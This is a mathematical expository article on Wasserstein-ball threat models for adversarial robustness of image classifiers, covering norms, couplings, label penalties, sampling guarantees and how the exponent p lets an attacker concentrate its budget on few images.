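# Wasserstein ambiguity sets for adversarial robustness: how the exponent p and the norm r divide a perturbation budget among images and pixels

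## Labelled images, adversarial perturbations and Wasserstein balls

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list. Small changes to the pixels, often too small for a person to notice, can make it choose the wrong class. These changes are called adversarial perturbations, and a classifier is robust if it stays accurate when an attacker makes them. Robustness therefore depends on what the attacker is allowed to do, and the usual rule caps the change to each image separately. A Wasserstein ball instead limits how far the attacker may move the probability distribution formed by the whole collection of images. The attacker can then change some images more than others, to a degree that depends on how the distance between distributions is measured.

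### Images, classifiers and losses

A digital image is a list of numbers. If each number lies between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), the image is a vector $x$ in $[0,1]^n$. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $n = 32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$. Below, we count each of these values as a separate pixel.

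A labelled image is a pair $(x, y)$ of an image $x$ and its correct class $y$, one of $m$ classes. A labelled distribution is a probability distribution over such pairs. The true distribution is unknown, so in practice the reference distribution $P$ is the empirical distribution, which gives probability $1/N$ to each of the $N$ labelled images in a training or test set.

A classifier $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ turns an image into $m$ scores and predicts the class with the highest score. Its clean accuracy is the probability, under $P$, that the prediction equals the label. Accuracy is hard to optimize directly because a tiny change in $\theta$ usually doesn't change the number of errors. Training therefore lowers a surrogate loss $L(f_\theta(x), y)$, which is smooth and is large when the classifier does badly. The most common surrogate is cross-entropy, which converts the scores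 into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. The loss on an image is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.30 when it is 0.1.

An adversarial perturbation of a correctly classified image $x$ is a small vector $v$ such that $x + v$ is still an image, with every value in $[0,1]$, but the classifier mislabels it. The true label stays the same, since a photograph of a cat with a few faint specks still shows a cat. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) assume that the attacker knows the network and the data distribution completely, which is the hardest case for the defender.

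### Norms and dual norms

"Small" needs a measure. The $l_r$ norm of a vector $v$ is

$$\|v\|_r = \big(|v_1|^r + \dots + |v_n|^r\big)^{1/r}, \qquad 1 \le r < \infty,$$

and the $l_\infty$ norm is the largest of the $|v_i|$. With $r = 1$ the norm adds up all the pixel changes, with $r = 2$ it is the ordinary Euclidean length, and with $r = \infty$ only the most altered pixel counts. Take an image of two pixels and let the attacker brighten the first by 0.3 and darken the second by 0.4, so that $v = (0.3, -0.4)$. The three norms are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. Under the traditional pointwise threat model, the attacker may move every image by at most a budget $\delta$ in the chosen norm.

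Each norm has a dual norm, whose value at a vector $g$ is the largest inner product $\langle v, g\rangle = v_1 g_1 + \dots + v_n g_n$ over all $v$ with norm at most 1. The dual of the $l_r$ norm is the $l_s$ norm, where $r$ and $s$ are conjugate, meaning that $1/r + 1/s = 1$. We can reuse the same two numbers as an example, now as the entries of $g$.

| Pixel norm $r$ | Conjugate $s$ | Best $v$ of norm 1 for $g = (0.3, -0.4)$ | Dual norm of $g$ |
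|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | (0, −1) | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.5 |
| ∞ | 1 | (1, −1) | 0.7 |

The vector $g$ is usually the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel brightens. A small movement $v$ then changes the loss by about $\langle v, g\rangle$. An attacker who may move the image by $\delta$ in the $l_r$ norm can therefore raise the loss by about $\delta \|g\|_s$, where $\|\cdot\|_s$ is the dual norm, as long as $\delta$ is small and the pixels stay within their range.

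### Couplings and the Wasserstein distance

To compare two distributions, we have to decide which part of the first becomes which part of the second. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) picture the distributions as two piles of sand and a coupling as a plan for moving sand to turn one pile into the other. Formally, a coupling $\pi$ of $P$ and $Q$ is a joint distribution of an original labelled image $(x, y)$ and a perturbed one $(x', y')$, with marginal distribution $P$ for the original and $Q$ for the perturbed one. Two distributions generally have many couplings, and some move the sand much further than others.

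Let $d$ be the distance between two labelled images: $\|x - x'\|_r$ when the labels agree and, in the version most common in this literature, infinity when they differ. For an exponent $p$ with $1 \le p < \infty$, the Wasserstein distance of order $p$ is

$$W_p(P, Q) = \inf_{\pi} \Big( \mathbf{E}_\pi\big[\, d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)^p \,\big] \Big)^{1/p}.$$

For each coupling, one raises every movement to the power $p$, averages over all the mass and takes the $p$-th root. The distance is the lowest value that any coupling achieves. (The infimum is a minimum that need only be approached.)

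For $p = \infty$, the distance $W_\infty(P, Q)$ is the largest movement under the best coupling, ignoring movements of probability zero. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, describes it as minimizing the worst displacement instead of an average one.

Suppose three images have one pixel each and share the same label. $P$ gives probability 1/3 to each of the pixel values 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and $Q$ gives probability 1/3 to each of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. One coupling keeps the images in order and moves their pixel values by 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Another keeps 0.1 fixed but sends 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.7 to 0.5, so the movements are 0, 0.5 and 0.2.

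| Coupling | $p = 1$ | $p = 2$ | $p = \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order | 0.100 | 0.129 | 0.200 |
| Last two crossed | 0.233 | 0.311 | 0.500 |

For example, the $p = 2$ entry in the first row is the square root of $(0 + 0.01 + 0.04)/3$. On a line, the coupling that preserves order is optimal for every exponent, so the first row gives the Wasserstein distances.

The distances in that row grow with $p$. Kuhn and colleagues show that, in general, $W_p$ never falls as $p$ rises, and that it tends to $W_\infty$. A high $p$ gives most of the weight to the longest movements, and in the limit only the longest one matters, however little probability mass makes it. If the image that moves from 0.7 to 0.9 carried a thousandth of the probability instead of a third, and the other two images shared the rest equally, $W_\infty$ would still be 0.2, while $W_1$ would fall from 0.1 to about 0.05. If $Q$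 instead brightened each of the three pixels by 0.1, the distance would be exactly 0.1 for every $p$, because all the images would move equally far.

The Wasserstein ball $B_\delta(P)$ contains all labelled distributions $Q$ with $W_p(P, Q) \le \delta$. For a budget of $\delta = 0.15$, the distribution $Q$ in the table lies inside the ball for $p = 1$ and $p = 2$ and outside it for $p = \infty$. For finite $p$, the ball is a distributional threat model, in which the attacker can choose how far to move each image as long as an average of the movements stays within the budget.

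The Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common measure of difference, is infinite whenever $Q$ gives probability to images that have none under $P$. Around an empirical distribution, it is therefore infinite whether an image in the data gains a faint speck or is replaced by an entirely new picture. A transport distance grows with the size of the change, so a ball around $P$ can include images absent from the data. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) claim this advantage for it in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*.

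### Ambiguity sets and distributionally robust optimization

An ambiguity set is a family of distributions that a decision-maker regards as possible. Distributionally robust optimization is a method for finding the decision with the best worst-case performance over that family. Kuhn and colleagues trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order if he knows only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, so an ambiguity set defined by them is loose. A Wasserstein ball is tighter, and one can shrink its radius until only the reference distribution remains.

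Applied to a classifier, the problem reads

$$\inf_{\theta}\; \sup_{Q \in B_\delta(P)} \mathbf{E}_Q\big[L(f_\theta(x), y)\big].$$

With the parameters fixed, the attacker picks the distribution in the ball with the highest expected loss. The designer then picks the parameters that minimize this highest loss. At $\delta = 0$, the attacker has no choice and the problem is ordinary training.

For a network that someone has already trained, only the inner problem remains. One can also pose it for accuracy in place of loss: robust accuracy is the lowest share of correctly classified images over all distributions in the ball,

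$$A_\delta = \inf_{Q \in B_\delta(P)} Q(\text{the prediction is correct}).$$

Computing either quantity exactly is generally infeasible. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for deep networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. An attack program finds a bad distribution in the ball, but not necessarily the worst one, so the accuracy left after the attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A classifier that stays accurate under a weak attack may lose accuracy under a stronger one.

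Several tools recur in the experiments. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), published by Goodfellow and colleagues in 2015, shifts every pixel by $\delta$ in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), from Madry and colleagues, takes many smaller steps and returns to the permitted set whenever a step leaves it. AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, is an ensemble of attacks, some of which have access to the network's internals, and serves as a benchmark for pointwise robustness. RobustBench is a public leaderboard and library of networks trained to resist attack.

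### Origin of the idea

In 2017 Staib and Jegelka's *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* connected adversarial training with distributionally robust optimization, which had developed separately. Adversarial training, which fits a network to perturbed copies of its training images, produced robust models in practice but had no guarantee of how far that robustness would carry over to new images. Distributionally robust optimization had such guarantees, but practical algorithms only for simple models. Staib and Jegelka showed that the pointwise attacker is the $p = \infty$ case of the Wasserstein attacker. If the true distribution lies within $\delta_1$ of the training set, then a bound on the worst-case loss over a ball of radius $\delta_1 + \delta_2$ also bounds the loss on the true distribution when an attacker moves each new image by up to $\delta_2$.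 The reliability of this guarantee depends on how well $\delta_1$ is estimated.

Sinha and colleagues worked on the same problem in parallel. They replaced the fixed budget with a penalty on each unit of transport cost, because a large enough penalty makes the attacker's problem easy to solve when the loss is smooth. With this change, they could no longer prescribe $\delta$ in advance.

Both papers used the ball mainly to train networks. According to Bai and colleagues, even researchers who trained against a distributional attacker tested their networks with pointwise attacks. Bai and colleagues built attacks for the distributional case, and they interpreted $p$ as an index of image-wise flexibility and $r$ as an index of pixel-wise flexibility. They offered this interpretation as an intuition. It becomes exact once one works out which movements of individual images a given $p$ allows, which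 changes to individual pixels a given $r$ allows, and how much the loss or accuracy can change in each case.

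## The penalty for mismatched labels

A labelled image can change in its pixels or in its class, and the pixel norm measures only the first kind of change. The label penalty $\kappa$ sets the price of the second. With it, the distance between two labelled images is

$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \|x - x'\|_r + \kappa\,\mathbf{1}\{y \neq y'\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y \neq y'\}$ equals 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree. An infinite $\kappa$ gives the usual distance, the label-preserving cost. A finite $\kappa$ lets the attacker change labels too, at a price. The choice matters for the statistical use of the ball as well, because it decides whether a ball around a training sample can contain the true distribution at all.

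### Infinite penalty: fixed class frequencies

Suppose that $\kappa$ is infinite and $W_p(P, Q)$ is finite. Then some coupling of $P$ and $Q$ has a finite cost. It moves no mass between different labels, since moving any positive amount would make the cost infinite, so $P$ and $Q$ have the same class frequencies. For images, the converse also holds. Points of $[0,1]^n$ are at most $n^{1/r}$ apart, so $W_p(P, Q)$ is finite whenever the class frequencies are equal.

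Let $w_c$ be the frequency of class $c$, and let $P_c$ and $Q_c$ be the distributions of the images within that class. A coupling that preserves labels is a collection of separate couplings, one per class, and we can optimize each on its own. Hence

$$W_p(P,Q)^p = \sum_c w_c\, W_p(P_c,Q_c)^p \quad (p<\infty), \qquad W_\infty(P,Q) = \max_{c:\,w_c>0} W_\infty(P_c,Q_c).$$

For example, let 80% of the images be cats and 20% dogs, and let the attacker move every cat by 0.05 and every dog by 0.2. The distance is 0.08 for $p = 1$, 0.1 for $p = 2$ and 0.2 for $p = \infty$.

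For finite $p$, the attacker can shift budget from one class to another, even though he cannot shift probability between classes. If he leaves all other classes alone, he can move class $c$ by $\delta / w_c^{1/p}$. With ten equally frequent classes, that is $10\delta$ for $p = 1$ and about $3.2\delta$ for $p = 2$. With the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, it is $100\delta$ for $p = 1$ and $10\delta$ for $p = 2$, unless the limits on pixel values stop him earlier. For $p = \infty$, each class has its own budget $\delta$, so leaving one class alone does not let him move another further.

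An infinite penalty suits test-time attacks, which leave the true label unchanged. Bai and colleagues choose the label-preserving cost for this reason, and add that a different distance would suit regression tasks, where the perturbation may change the quantity to be predicted. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, use the same cost for every exponent from 1 to infinity. They point out that because the class frequencies are fixed, adding a constant to the loss of each class, say 1 for every cat and 3 for every dog, raises the worst-case loss of all classifiers by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. This would fail under a finite penalty, because the attacker could relabel cats as dogs to increase the loss.

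The assumption that the label stays correct is harder to defend when single images move far. Under the $l_\infty$ norm, a movement of 0.5 can turn any image a uniform mid-grey. With a common budget of $\delta = 8/255$, about 0.031, the attacker can turn about 6.3% of all images grey for $p = 1$ and about 0.39% for $p = 2$. These images keep their labels, so the classifier, like a person, is wrong on all of them except those whose class happens to match its guess for grey. For $p = \infty$ the problem does not arise at this budget, since no image moves by more than 0.031.

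### Finite penalty: a limited share of flipped labels

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, used a finite $\kappa$ and the exponent $p = 1$. They described $\kappa$ as the relative emphasis between feature mismatch and label uncertainty. (Features are the inputs of a classifier, which for images are the pixels.)

A short calculation gives the largest share of labels that can change. Wherever the labels differ, the distance is at least $\kappa$, so $d^p \geq \kappa^p\,\mathbf{1}\{y \neq y'\}$. Averaging over the optimal coupling $\pi$ of a distribution in the ball, we get

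$$\kappa^p\, \pi(y \neq y') \le \mathbf{E}_\pi[d^p] \le \delta^p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi(y \neq y') \le (\delta/\kappa)^p.$$

If $\delta \le \kappa$, the attacker reaches this limit by flipping exactly that share of the labels and changing no pixels. For $p = \infty$, the attacker can flip no labels if $\delta < \kappa$ and all of them if $\delta \ge \kappa$.

| Largest share of flipped labels, $\kappa = 1$ | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.5$ | $\delta = 1$ |
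|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| $p = 2$ | 1% | 25% | 100% |
| $p = \infty$ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Label flips and pixel changes draw on the same budget. For $p = 1$, flipping one image's label and moving another image uses as much of the budget as doing both to the same image. For $p = 2$, doing both to one image uses more. With $\kappa = 1$ and a movement of 0.5, doing both to one image adds $1.5^2 = 2.25$ to the sum of squares, while making the two changes on separate images adds $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$.

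A finite penalty $\kappa$ also lets the attacker produce an error by changing a correctly classified image's label instead of pushing the image to the nearest point where the classifier errs. The length of that push is the distance to misclassification. If a label change counts as a perturbation of size $\kappa$, the smallest perturbation that produces an error is the smaller of $\kappa$ and this distance. No push within the cube is longer than $n^{1/r}$, so a penalty of at least $n^{1/r}$ gives the same robust accuracy as an infinite penalty, provided the classifier does not give every possible image the same class. For CIFAR-10, the threshold $n^{1/r}$ is 1 under the $l_\infty$ norm and about 55 under the $l_2$ norm.

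In logistic regression we can see which labels the attacker would flip. The model has a weight vector $\beta$ and two labels, $+1$ and $-1$, and gives the label $y$ the probability $1/(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m = y\langle \beta, x\rangle$ is the margin. A large positive margin means a confident correct prediction. A flip replaces the loss $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ with $\log(1 + e^{m})$, which is larger by exactly $m$. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that at the optimum the worst-case loss over the ball equals

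$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \log(1+e^{-m_i}) \;+\; \lambda\delta \;+\; \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \max\{0,\; m_i - \lambda\kappa\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the amount of loss the attacker could add with one more unit of the budget $\delta$. Flipping a label uses $\kappa$ units, so it is worthwhile only if $m_i$ exceeds $\lambda\kappa$. The attacker therefore flips the labels of examples on which the classifier is correct and most confident. As $\kappa$ grows, the last sum vanishes and $\lambda$ tends to the dual norm of $\beta$. The problem then becomes regularized logistic regression, which adds $\delta$ times this norm to the average loss to discourage large weights. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues accordingly interpret $\kappa$ as trust in the training labels.

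They also argue against an infinite penalty because they think it forces every distribution in the ball to keep the two classes on separate sets of inputs, so that the label becomes a function of the input. The definition does not imply this, since an infinite penalty fixes how many cats and dogs there are but allows their images to overlap. For example, if one-pixel images show a cat at 0.4 and a dog at 0.5, an attacker with a budget of 0.05 can move both to 0.45, which gives the same image both labels. The case for a finite $\kappa$ therefore has to rest on label errors and sampling, which we discuss below.

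In *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025), Cui, Long and colleagues use a finite penalty against label noise. Their method sets a target for the expected loss, rather than a budget, and minimizes the rate at which the loss can exceed this target as the distribution moves away from the data. They suggest choosing the penalty by domain knowledge or cross-validation. For cross-entropy and class scores that are linear in the input, they find that label changes no longer affect the problem once the penalty is at least the norm of the longest input vector. This is because exchanging two labels changes the loss by at most the norm of the input times the dual norm of the difference between the labels' weight vectors. With a penalty this large, moving pixels by the same distance can do as much harm. Images in $[0,1]^n$ have norm at most $n^{1/r}$, so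 the threshold we found for robust accuracy is also sufficient here.

Values of $\kappa$ from different papers are not always comparable. With labels $+1$ and $-1$, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues use the penalty $\kappa|y - y'|/2$, which equals $\kappa$ for a flipped label. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses $\kappa|y - y'|$, which equals $2\kappa$ for the same flip, and recommends setting $\kappa$ to infinity if mislabelling is not a concern.

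### Test-time attacks, label noise and poisoned data

Annotators make mistakes or disagree, which introduces label noise. A ball with a finite $\kappa$ around the recorded data can still contain the correctly labeled data. If a share $\rho$ of the labels is wrong and the pixels are right, the distance between the two is at most $\kappa\rho^{1/p}$. With $\kappa = 1$ and 5% wrong labels, a budget of 0.05 is enough for $p = 1$, but the designer may need 0.22 for $p = 2$ and the whole penalty of 1 for $p = \infty$. The budget also permits pixel changes, so a designer who raises $\delta$ to cover label noise has to guard against larger perturbations of the images.

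A classifier can also withstand flipped labels without a finite penalty. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, report that their robust linear classifiers withstood flipped labels on a number of samples remarkably well. In their analysis, the objective with noisy labels is a combination of two objectives without noise.

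Poisoned data are training data that an attacker has tampered with. If the attacker changes only labels, the calculation for label noise applies, with $\rho$ as the share of records he controls. If he can also replace the images, each record may move a distance of up to $n^{1/r} + \kappa$, and the budget has to grow accordingly. An ambiguity set with an infinite penalty can cover poisoned images that keep their labels, but no budget is large enough once the attacker changes the class frequencies. The papers discussed here that use finite penalties justify them by sampling error and noisy labels, so applying them to poisoning extends their argument.

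A designer may face both sampling error and a test-time attack. Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024) model the two separately in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*. A ball with $p = 1$ and a finite $\kappa$ accounts for the difference between the training sample and the true distribution. For each distribution in this ball, an attacker may move every input by up to a separate budget $\alpha$ without changing its label. They advise against widening the pointwise attack to cover sampling error too, because the usual pointwise formulation ignores labels and, for $p = \infty$, the radius needed for a meaningful guarantee on new data is typically too large.

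| Work | Exponent | Label penalty | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | mainly 2 and ∞ | infinite | test-time attack |
| Le and colleagues | 1 to ∞ | infinite | test-time attack |
| Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues | 1 | finite | sampling error, unreliable labels |
| Cui and colleagues | 1 | finite | shifts in inputs, label noise |
| Selvi and colleagues, outer ball | 1 | finite | sampling error |
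| Selvi and colleagues, inner attack | ∞ | labels fixed | test-time attack |

### Does the ball contain the true distribution?

The ball around the training sample can be read statistically as a confidence region, large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. The worst-case expected loss over the ball is then an upper bound on the true expected loss with the same probability. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove such a guarantee for $p = 1$ and finite $\kappa$, with a radius that shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

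If $\kappa$ is infinite, the guarantee fails for ordinary random samples. Suppose ten classes are equally common in the true distribution $P$ and we draw 50,000 labelled images at random. If the sample has 5,001 cats, 4,999 dogs and 5,000 images of every other class, its distance from $P$ is infinite, so no ball of finite radius around the sample contains $P$. The chance of drawing exactly 5,000 images of every class is about $2 \times 10^{-20}$. For other class frequencies, an exact match may be impossible, because the frequencies in a sample of 50,000 are always multiples of 1/50,000.

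This affects the out-of-sample results of Bai and colleagues. For $1 < p < n/2$, they take over the following bounds from work by Fournier and Guillin (2015) and others on the distance between a distribution and a random sample from it:

$$\mathbf{E}\big[W_p(\hat P, P)\big] \le K N^{-1/n}, \qquad \Pr\big(W_p(\hat P, P) \ge \varepsilon\big) \le K e^{-K N \varepsilon^n}.$$

$\hat P$ is the empirical distribution of the $N$ training images, $\varepsilon$ is the allowance for sampling error, and $K$ depends only on $p$ and $n$. Fournier and Guillin's theorem is about distributions on Euclidean space. Bai and colleagues apply it to labelled images under the label-preserving cost, where neither bound can hold in general. If at least two classes have positive probability, the class frequencies in a sample can differ from the true ones, so the expected distance is infinite for every $N$. In the second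 bound, the probability on the left tends to 1 as $N$ grows, while the right-hand side tends to 0.

Three results depend on these bounds. First, with high probability, test accuracy is at least the training accuracy times a lower bound on the share of that accuracy that survives an attack of size $2\varepsilon$. Second, the worst-case loss under $P$ exceeds the one under $\hat P$ by at most $L\varepsilon$, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with distance. The third result combines the two arguments to limit the accuracy lost to an attack under $P$. The proof of the second result requires the ball of radius $\delta$ around $P$ to fit into the ball of radius $\delta + \varepsilon$ around $\hat P$, but these balls have no distribution in common when the class frequencies of $P$ and $\hat P$ differ.

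A counterexample shows that the second result itself is false as stated. Let two classes be equally common, and take a network that ignores its input and always gives the first class a probability of 0.9. Its loss is 0.11 on every image of the first class and 2.30 on every image of the second. The true loss therefore exceeds the sample loss whenever fewer than half of the sampled images belong to the second class, which happens about half the time. But changing pixels has no effect on the loss, so $L$ can be as small as we like, and the result then implies that the true loss almost never exceeds the sample loss when $N$ is large. The excess is typically only about 0.005 for 50,000 images, but the bound has no term for it.

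The version published at NeurIPS 2023 does not fix this. It has the same cost, bounds and corollaries as the June 2023 preprint, and neither adds a condition on class frequencies. In both, Bai and colleagues leave testing these results empirically to future work. Their attacks are unaffected because the attacks perturb the test images directly and never compare a sample with the true distribution.

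One repair is to match the class frequencies. CIFAR-10 has exactly 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images per class, so the two sets lie at a finite distance from each other and from any true distribution with equal class frequencies. The bounds assume that the images are independent draws from $P$. This no longer holds when the class counts are fixed, but we can treat the images as independent draws within each class. By the class-by-class formula, if every class of the sample lies within $\varepsilon$ of its true counterpart, the whole sample lies within $\varepsilon$ of $P$. The probability of failure is at most the sum of the classes' failure probabilities, each computed from that class's 5,000 images. If a sample is unbalanced and the true frequencies are known, we can reweight the images to match them, which the setup of Le and colleagues allows. Neither method helps if the frequencies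 change after training, for example because users upload far more cats than trucks.

The other repair is a finite $\kappa$, and how well it works depends heavily on $p$. In a random sample of 50,000 images from ten equally common classes, about 270 images, or roughly 0.5%, typically have to change class to restore the balance. By the bound on flipped labels, the distance from $P$ is at least $\kappa$ times the $p$-th root of this share. With $\kappa = 1$, it is at least about 0.005 for $p = 1$, 0.07 for $p = 2$ and 1 for $p = \infty$. Only the value for $p = 1$ fits within the common attack budget of 0.031 under the $l_\infty$ norm. Under this norm, $\kappa = 1$ also leaves robust accuracy as it was under the infinite penalty, so the repair has little downside for $p = 1$.

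A finite distance can still be too large to be useful. For $N = 50{,}000$ and $n = 3{,}072$, the factor $N^{-1/n}$ is about 0.9965. The bound on the expected distance is only 0.35% lower than for a sample of one image, and halving it would take $2^{3072}$ times as many images. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, $\varepsilon^n$ is about $10^{-4619}$, so the bound on the probability is uninformative for 50,000 images unless the constant in the exponent is enormous. The radius in the theorem of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues shrinks at the same rate in large samples. Such guarantees are more realistic for small tables of data. For instance, *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* fits logistic regression to 299 heart failure records with 12 variables each, for which the factor is 0.62.

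Bounds that don't depend on the dimension need other assumptions. According to Bai and colleagues, Gao (2022) obtains one when the loss is Lipschitz, meaning that its rate of change is bounded, and the reference distribution has light tails, meaning that extreme inputs are very rare. Images always satisfy the second condition because their pixel values are bounded, so the Lipschitz condition is the demanding one. Under an infinite penalty, though, it doesn't limit how much the loss can differ between two labels. The network that ignores its input meets the condition with a constant close to zero, but its true loss still exceeds its sample loss in half of all samples. With a finite penalty $\kappa$, the network's constant is at least $2.19/\kappa$, the difference between its two losses divided by the penalty, and a bound that contains this constant can allow for errors in the class frequencies.

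## The exponent p and the division of the budget among images

Once the labels are fixed, the attacker can change only pixel values. For finite $p$, the attacker can shift budget between individual images, just as between classes, and a lower $p$ penalizes an uneven division less.

### A common budget for N images

Let the reference distribution give probability $1/N$ to each of $N$ labelled images, and let the attacker move the $i$-th image by a distance $d_i$ in the $l_r$ norm without changing its label. Pairing each image with its own perturbed copy is one possible coupling, so the new distribution lies in the Wasserstein ball whenever

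$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N d_i^{\,p} \le \delta^p .$$

The converse can fail if $d_i$ is the actual movement of each image, because a distribution doesn't specify which image became which. If two cat pictures turn into each other, both have moved, but the distribution is unchanged. Between two sets of $N$ equally likely images, some optimal coupling matches the images one to one. If $d_i$ is instead the distance between image $i$ and its match, the inequality holds exactly when the perturbed set lies in the ball. For $p = \infty$, the inequality becomes $d_i \le \delta$ for every image.

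We can also write the constraint as a single norm. Let $v_i$ be the vector of pixel changes in the $i$-th image, and let $V$ be the matrix with columns $v_1, \dots, v_N$. Then the condition reads

$$\|V\|_{p,r} = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^N \|v_i\|_r^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} \le N^{1/p}\,\delta .$$

This mixed norm takes the $l_r$ norm over the pixels of each image and then the $l_p$ norm over the images. Staib and Jegelka build their training algorithm on this form, though they write $q$ for the pixel norm. If $p = r = 2$, $V$ can be treated as a list of $nN$ numbers whose Euclidean length may not exceed $\sqrt N\,\delta$, so it makes no difference to the budget whether two altered pixels belong to the same image. If $p = 2$ and $r = \infty$, an attacker who has changed one pixel by 0.1 can change every other pixel of that image by 0.1 without using more of the budget, but doing the same to a second image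 uses more.

The ball also contains distributions that split one image's probability among several images. Suppose the data consist of a single image, the classifier errs once the image has moved by 0.2, and the attacker has a budget of 0.1 with $p = 1$. Moving the whole image by 0.1 leaves the prediction correct, but moving half of its probability by 0.2 uses the same budget and lowers accuracy to one half. This split is like tossing a coin to decide whether to attack. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) describes attackers as random rules that draw the perturbed image from a distribution that depends on the original.

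With many images, splitting has little effect. Staib and Jegelka use a result by Gao and Kleywegt to explain that the worst case needs to split at most one image between two destinations. Sending that image entirely to the nearer one keeps the attack within the budget and affects only $1/N$ of the probability. Robust accuracy therefore changes by at most $1/N$, which is 0.01 percentage points for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The worst-case loss changes by at most $LD/N$, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with distance and $D$ is the greatest distance between two images.

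### Why a smaller exponent gives the attacker more freedom

Take two exponents $p < p'$, both finite, and any coupling with movements $d$. Since $t \mapsto t^{p'/p}$ is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbf{E}\big[d^{\,p'}\big] = \mathbf{E}\big[(d^{\,p})^{p'/p}\big] \ge \big(\mathbf{E}[d^{\,p}]\big)^{p'/p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \big(\mathbf{E}[d^{\,p}]\big)^{1/p} \le \big(\mathbf{E}[d^{\,p'}]\big)^{1/p'} .$$

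A coupling that satisfies the budget for $p'$ therefore also satisfies it for $p$. This also holds for $p' = \infty$, because an average cannot exceed the largest value. At the same $\delta$, the ball for the smaller exponent $p$ thus contains the ball for $p'$, so lowering $p$ can only raise the worst-case loss and lower robust accuracy.

A ball with a smaller p can also lie inside a ball with a larger p if the second has a larger budget. No movement within the cube is longer than $D = n^{1/r}$, so $d^{\,p'} \le D^{p'-p} d^{\,p}$. Under the $l_\infty$ norm, $D = 1$, so $W_2 \le \sqrt{W_1}$. The ball with $p = 1$ and $\delta = 8/255 \approx 0.031$ therefore lies inside the ball with $p = 2$ and $\delta \approx 0.177$, and a guarantee for the second also holds for the first. A ball with $p = \infty$ contains the ball with $p = 1$ only if its radius is at least the longest possible movement,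 because the attacker with $p = 1$ can always move a tiny share of the probability that far.

To see how much freedom a given exponent allows, let the attacker move a share $f$ of the images by the same distance $t$ and leave the others alone. As with a single class, he uses up the budget when $f t^p = \delta^p$, so

$$t = \delta\, f^{-1/p} .$$

If only a quarter of the images move, each can move by $4\delta$ for $p = 1$, by $2\delta$ for $p = 2$ and by $\delta$ for $p = \infty$. These differences grow quickly as the share of images that move shrinks.

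| Share of images moved | $p = 1$ | $p = 2$ | $p = 4$ | $p = \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $\delta$ | $\delta$ | $\delta$ | $\delta$ |
| 1/4 | $4\delta$ | $2\delta$ | $1.4\delta$ | $\delta$ |
| 1/100 | $100\delta$ | $10\delta$ | $3.2\delta$ | $\delta$ |
| 1/10,000 | $10{,}000\delta$ | $100\delta$ | $10\delta$ | $\delta$ |

Kuhn and colleagues find the same factor in a result about risk, measured as the average loss over the worst share $f$ of cases. The loss is linear in the input, and the input can take any value. For $1 < p < \infty$, an attacker with budget $\delta$ can raise this average by $\delta f^{-1/p}$ times the dual norm of the loss's coefficients. The best attack uses the whole budget on that worst share.

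No attack within the budget can move a larger share that far. The argument that limited the share of flipped labels, with $t$ in place of $\kappa$, gives Markov's inequality,

$$\pi(d \ge t) \le (\delta/t)^p .$$

For $p = 1$, at most half of the images can move by $2\delta$ or more. The limit is a quarter for $p = 2$ and about 6% for $p = 4$. For movements of $10\delta$ or more, the limits for the same exponents are 10%, 1% and 0.01%.

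The pixel range $[0,1]$ also limits how far an image can move. For $\delta = 8/255$, the formula allows a single image among 10,000 to move by 314 if $p = 1$ and by 3.14 if $p = 2$. Under the $l_\infty$ norm, however, no image can move by more than 1, and a uniformly mid-grey one can move by only 0.5. To use the whole budget, the attacker therefore has to spread it over at least 314 images for $p = 1$ and at least ten for $p = 2$. For $p = 4$, the formula gives 0.31, so one image can use the whole budget. Under the $l_2$ norm, images can move further, and the longest possible distance for a CIFAR-10 image is about 55. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $p = 2$, one image could use the whole budget by moving 50, but only if most of its pixel values are close to 0 or 1.

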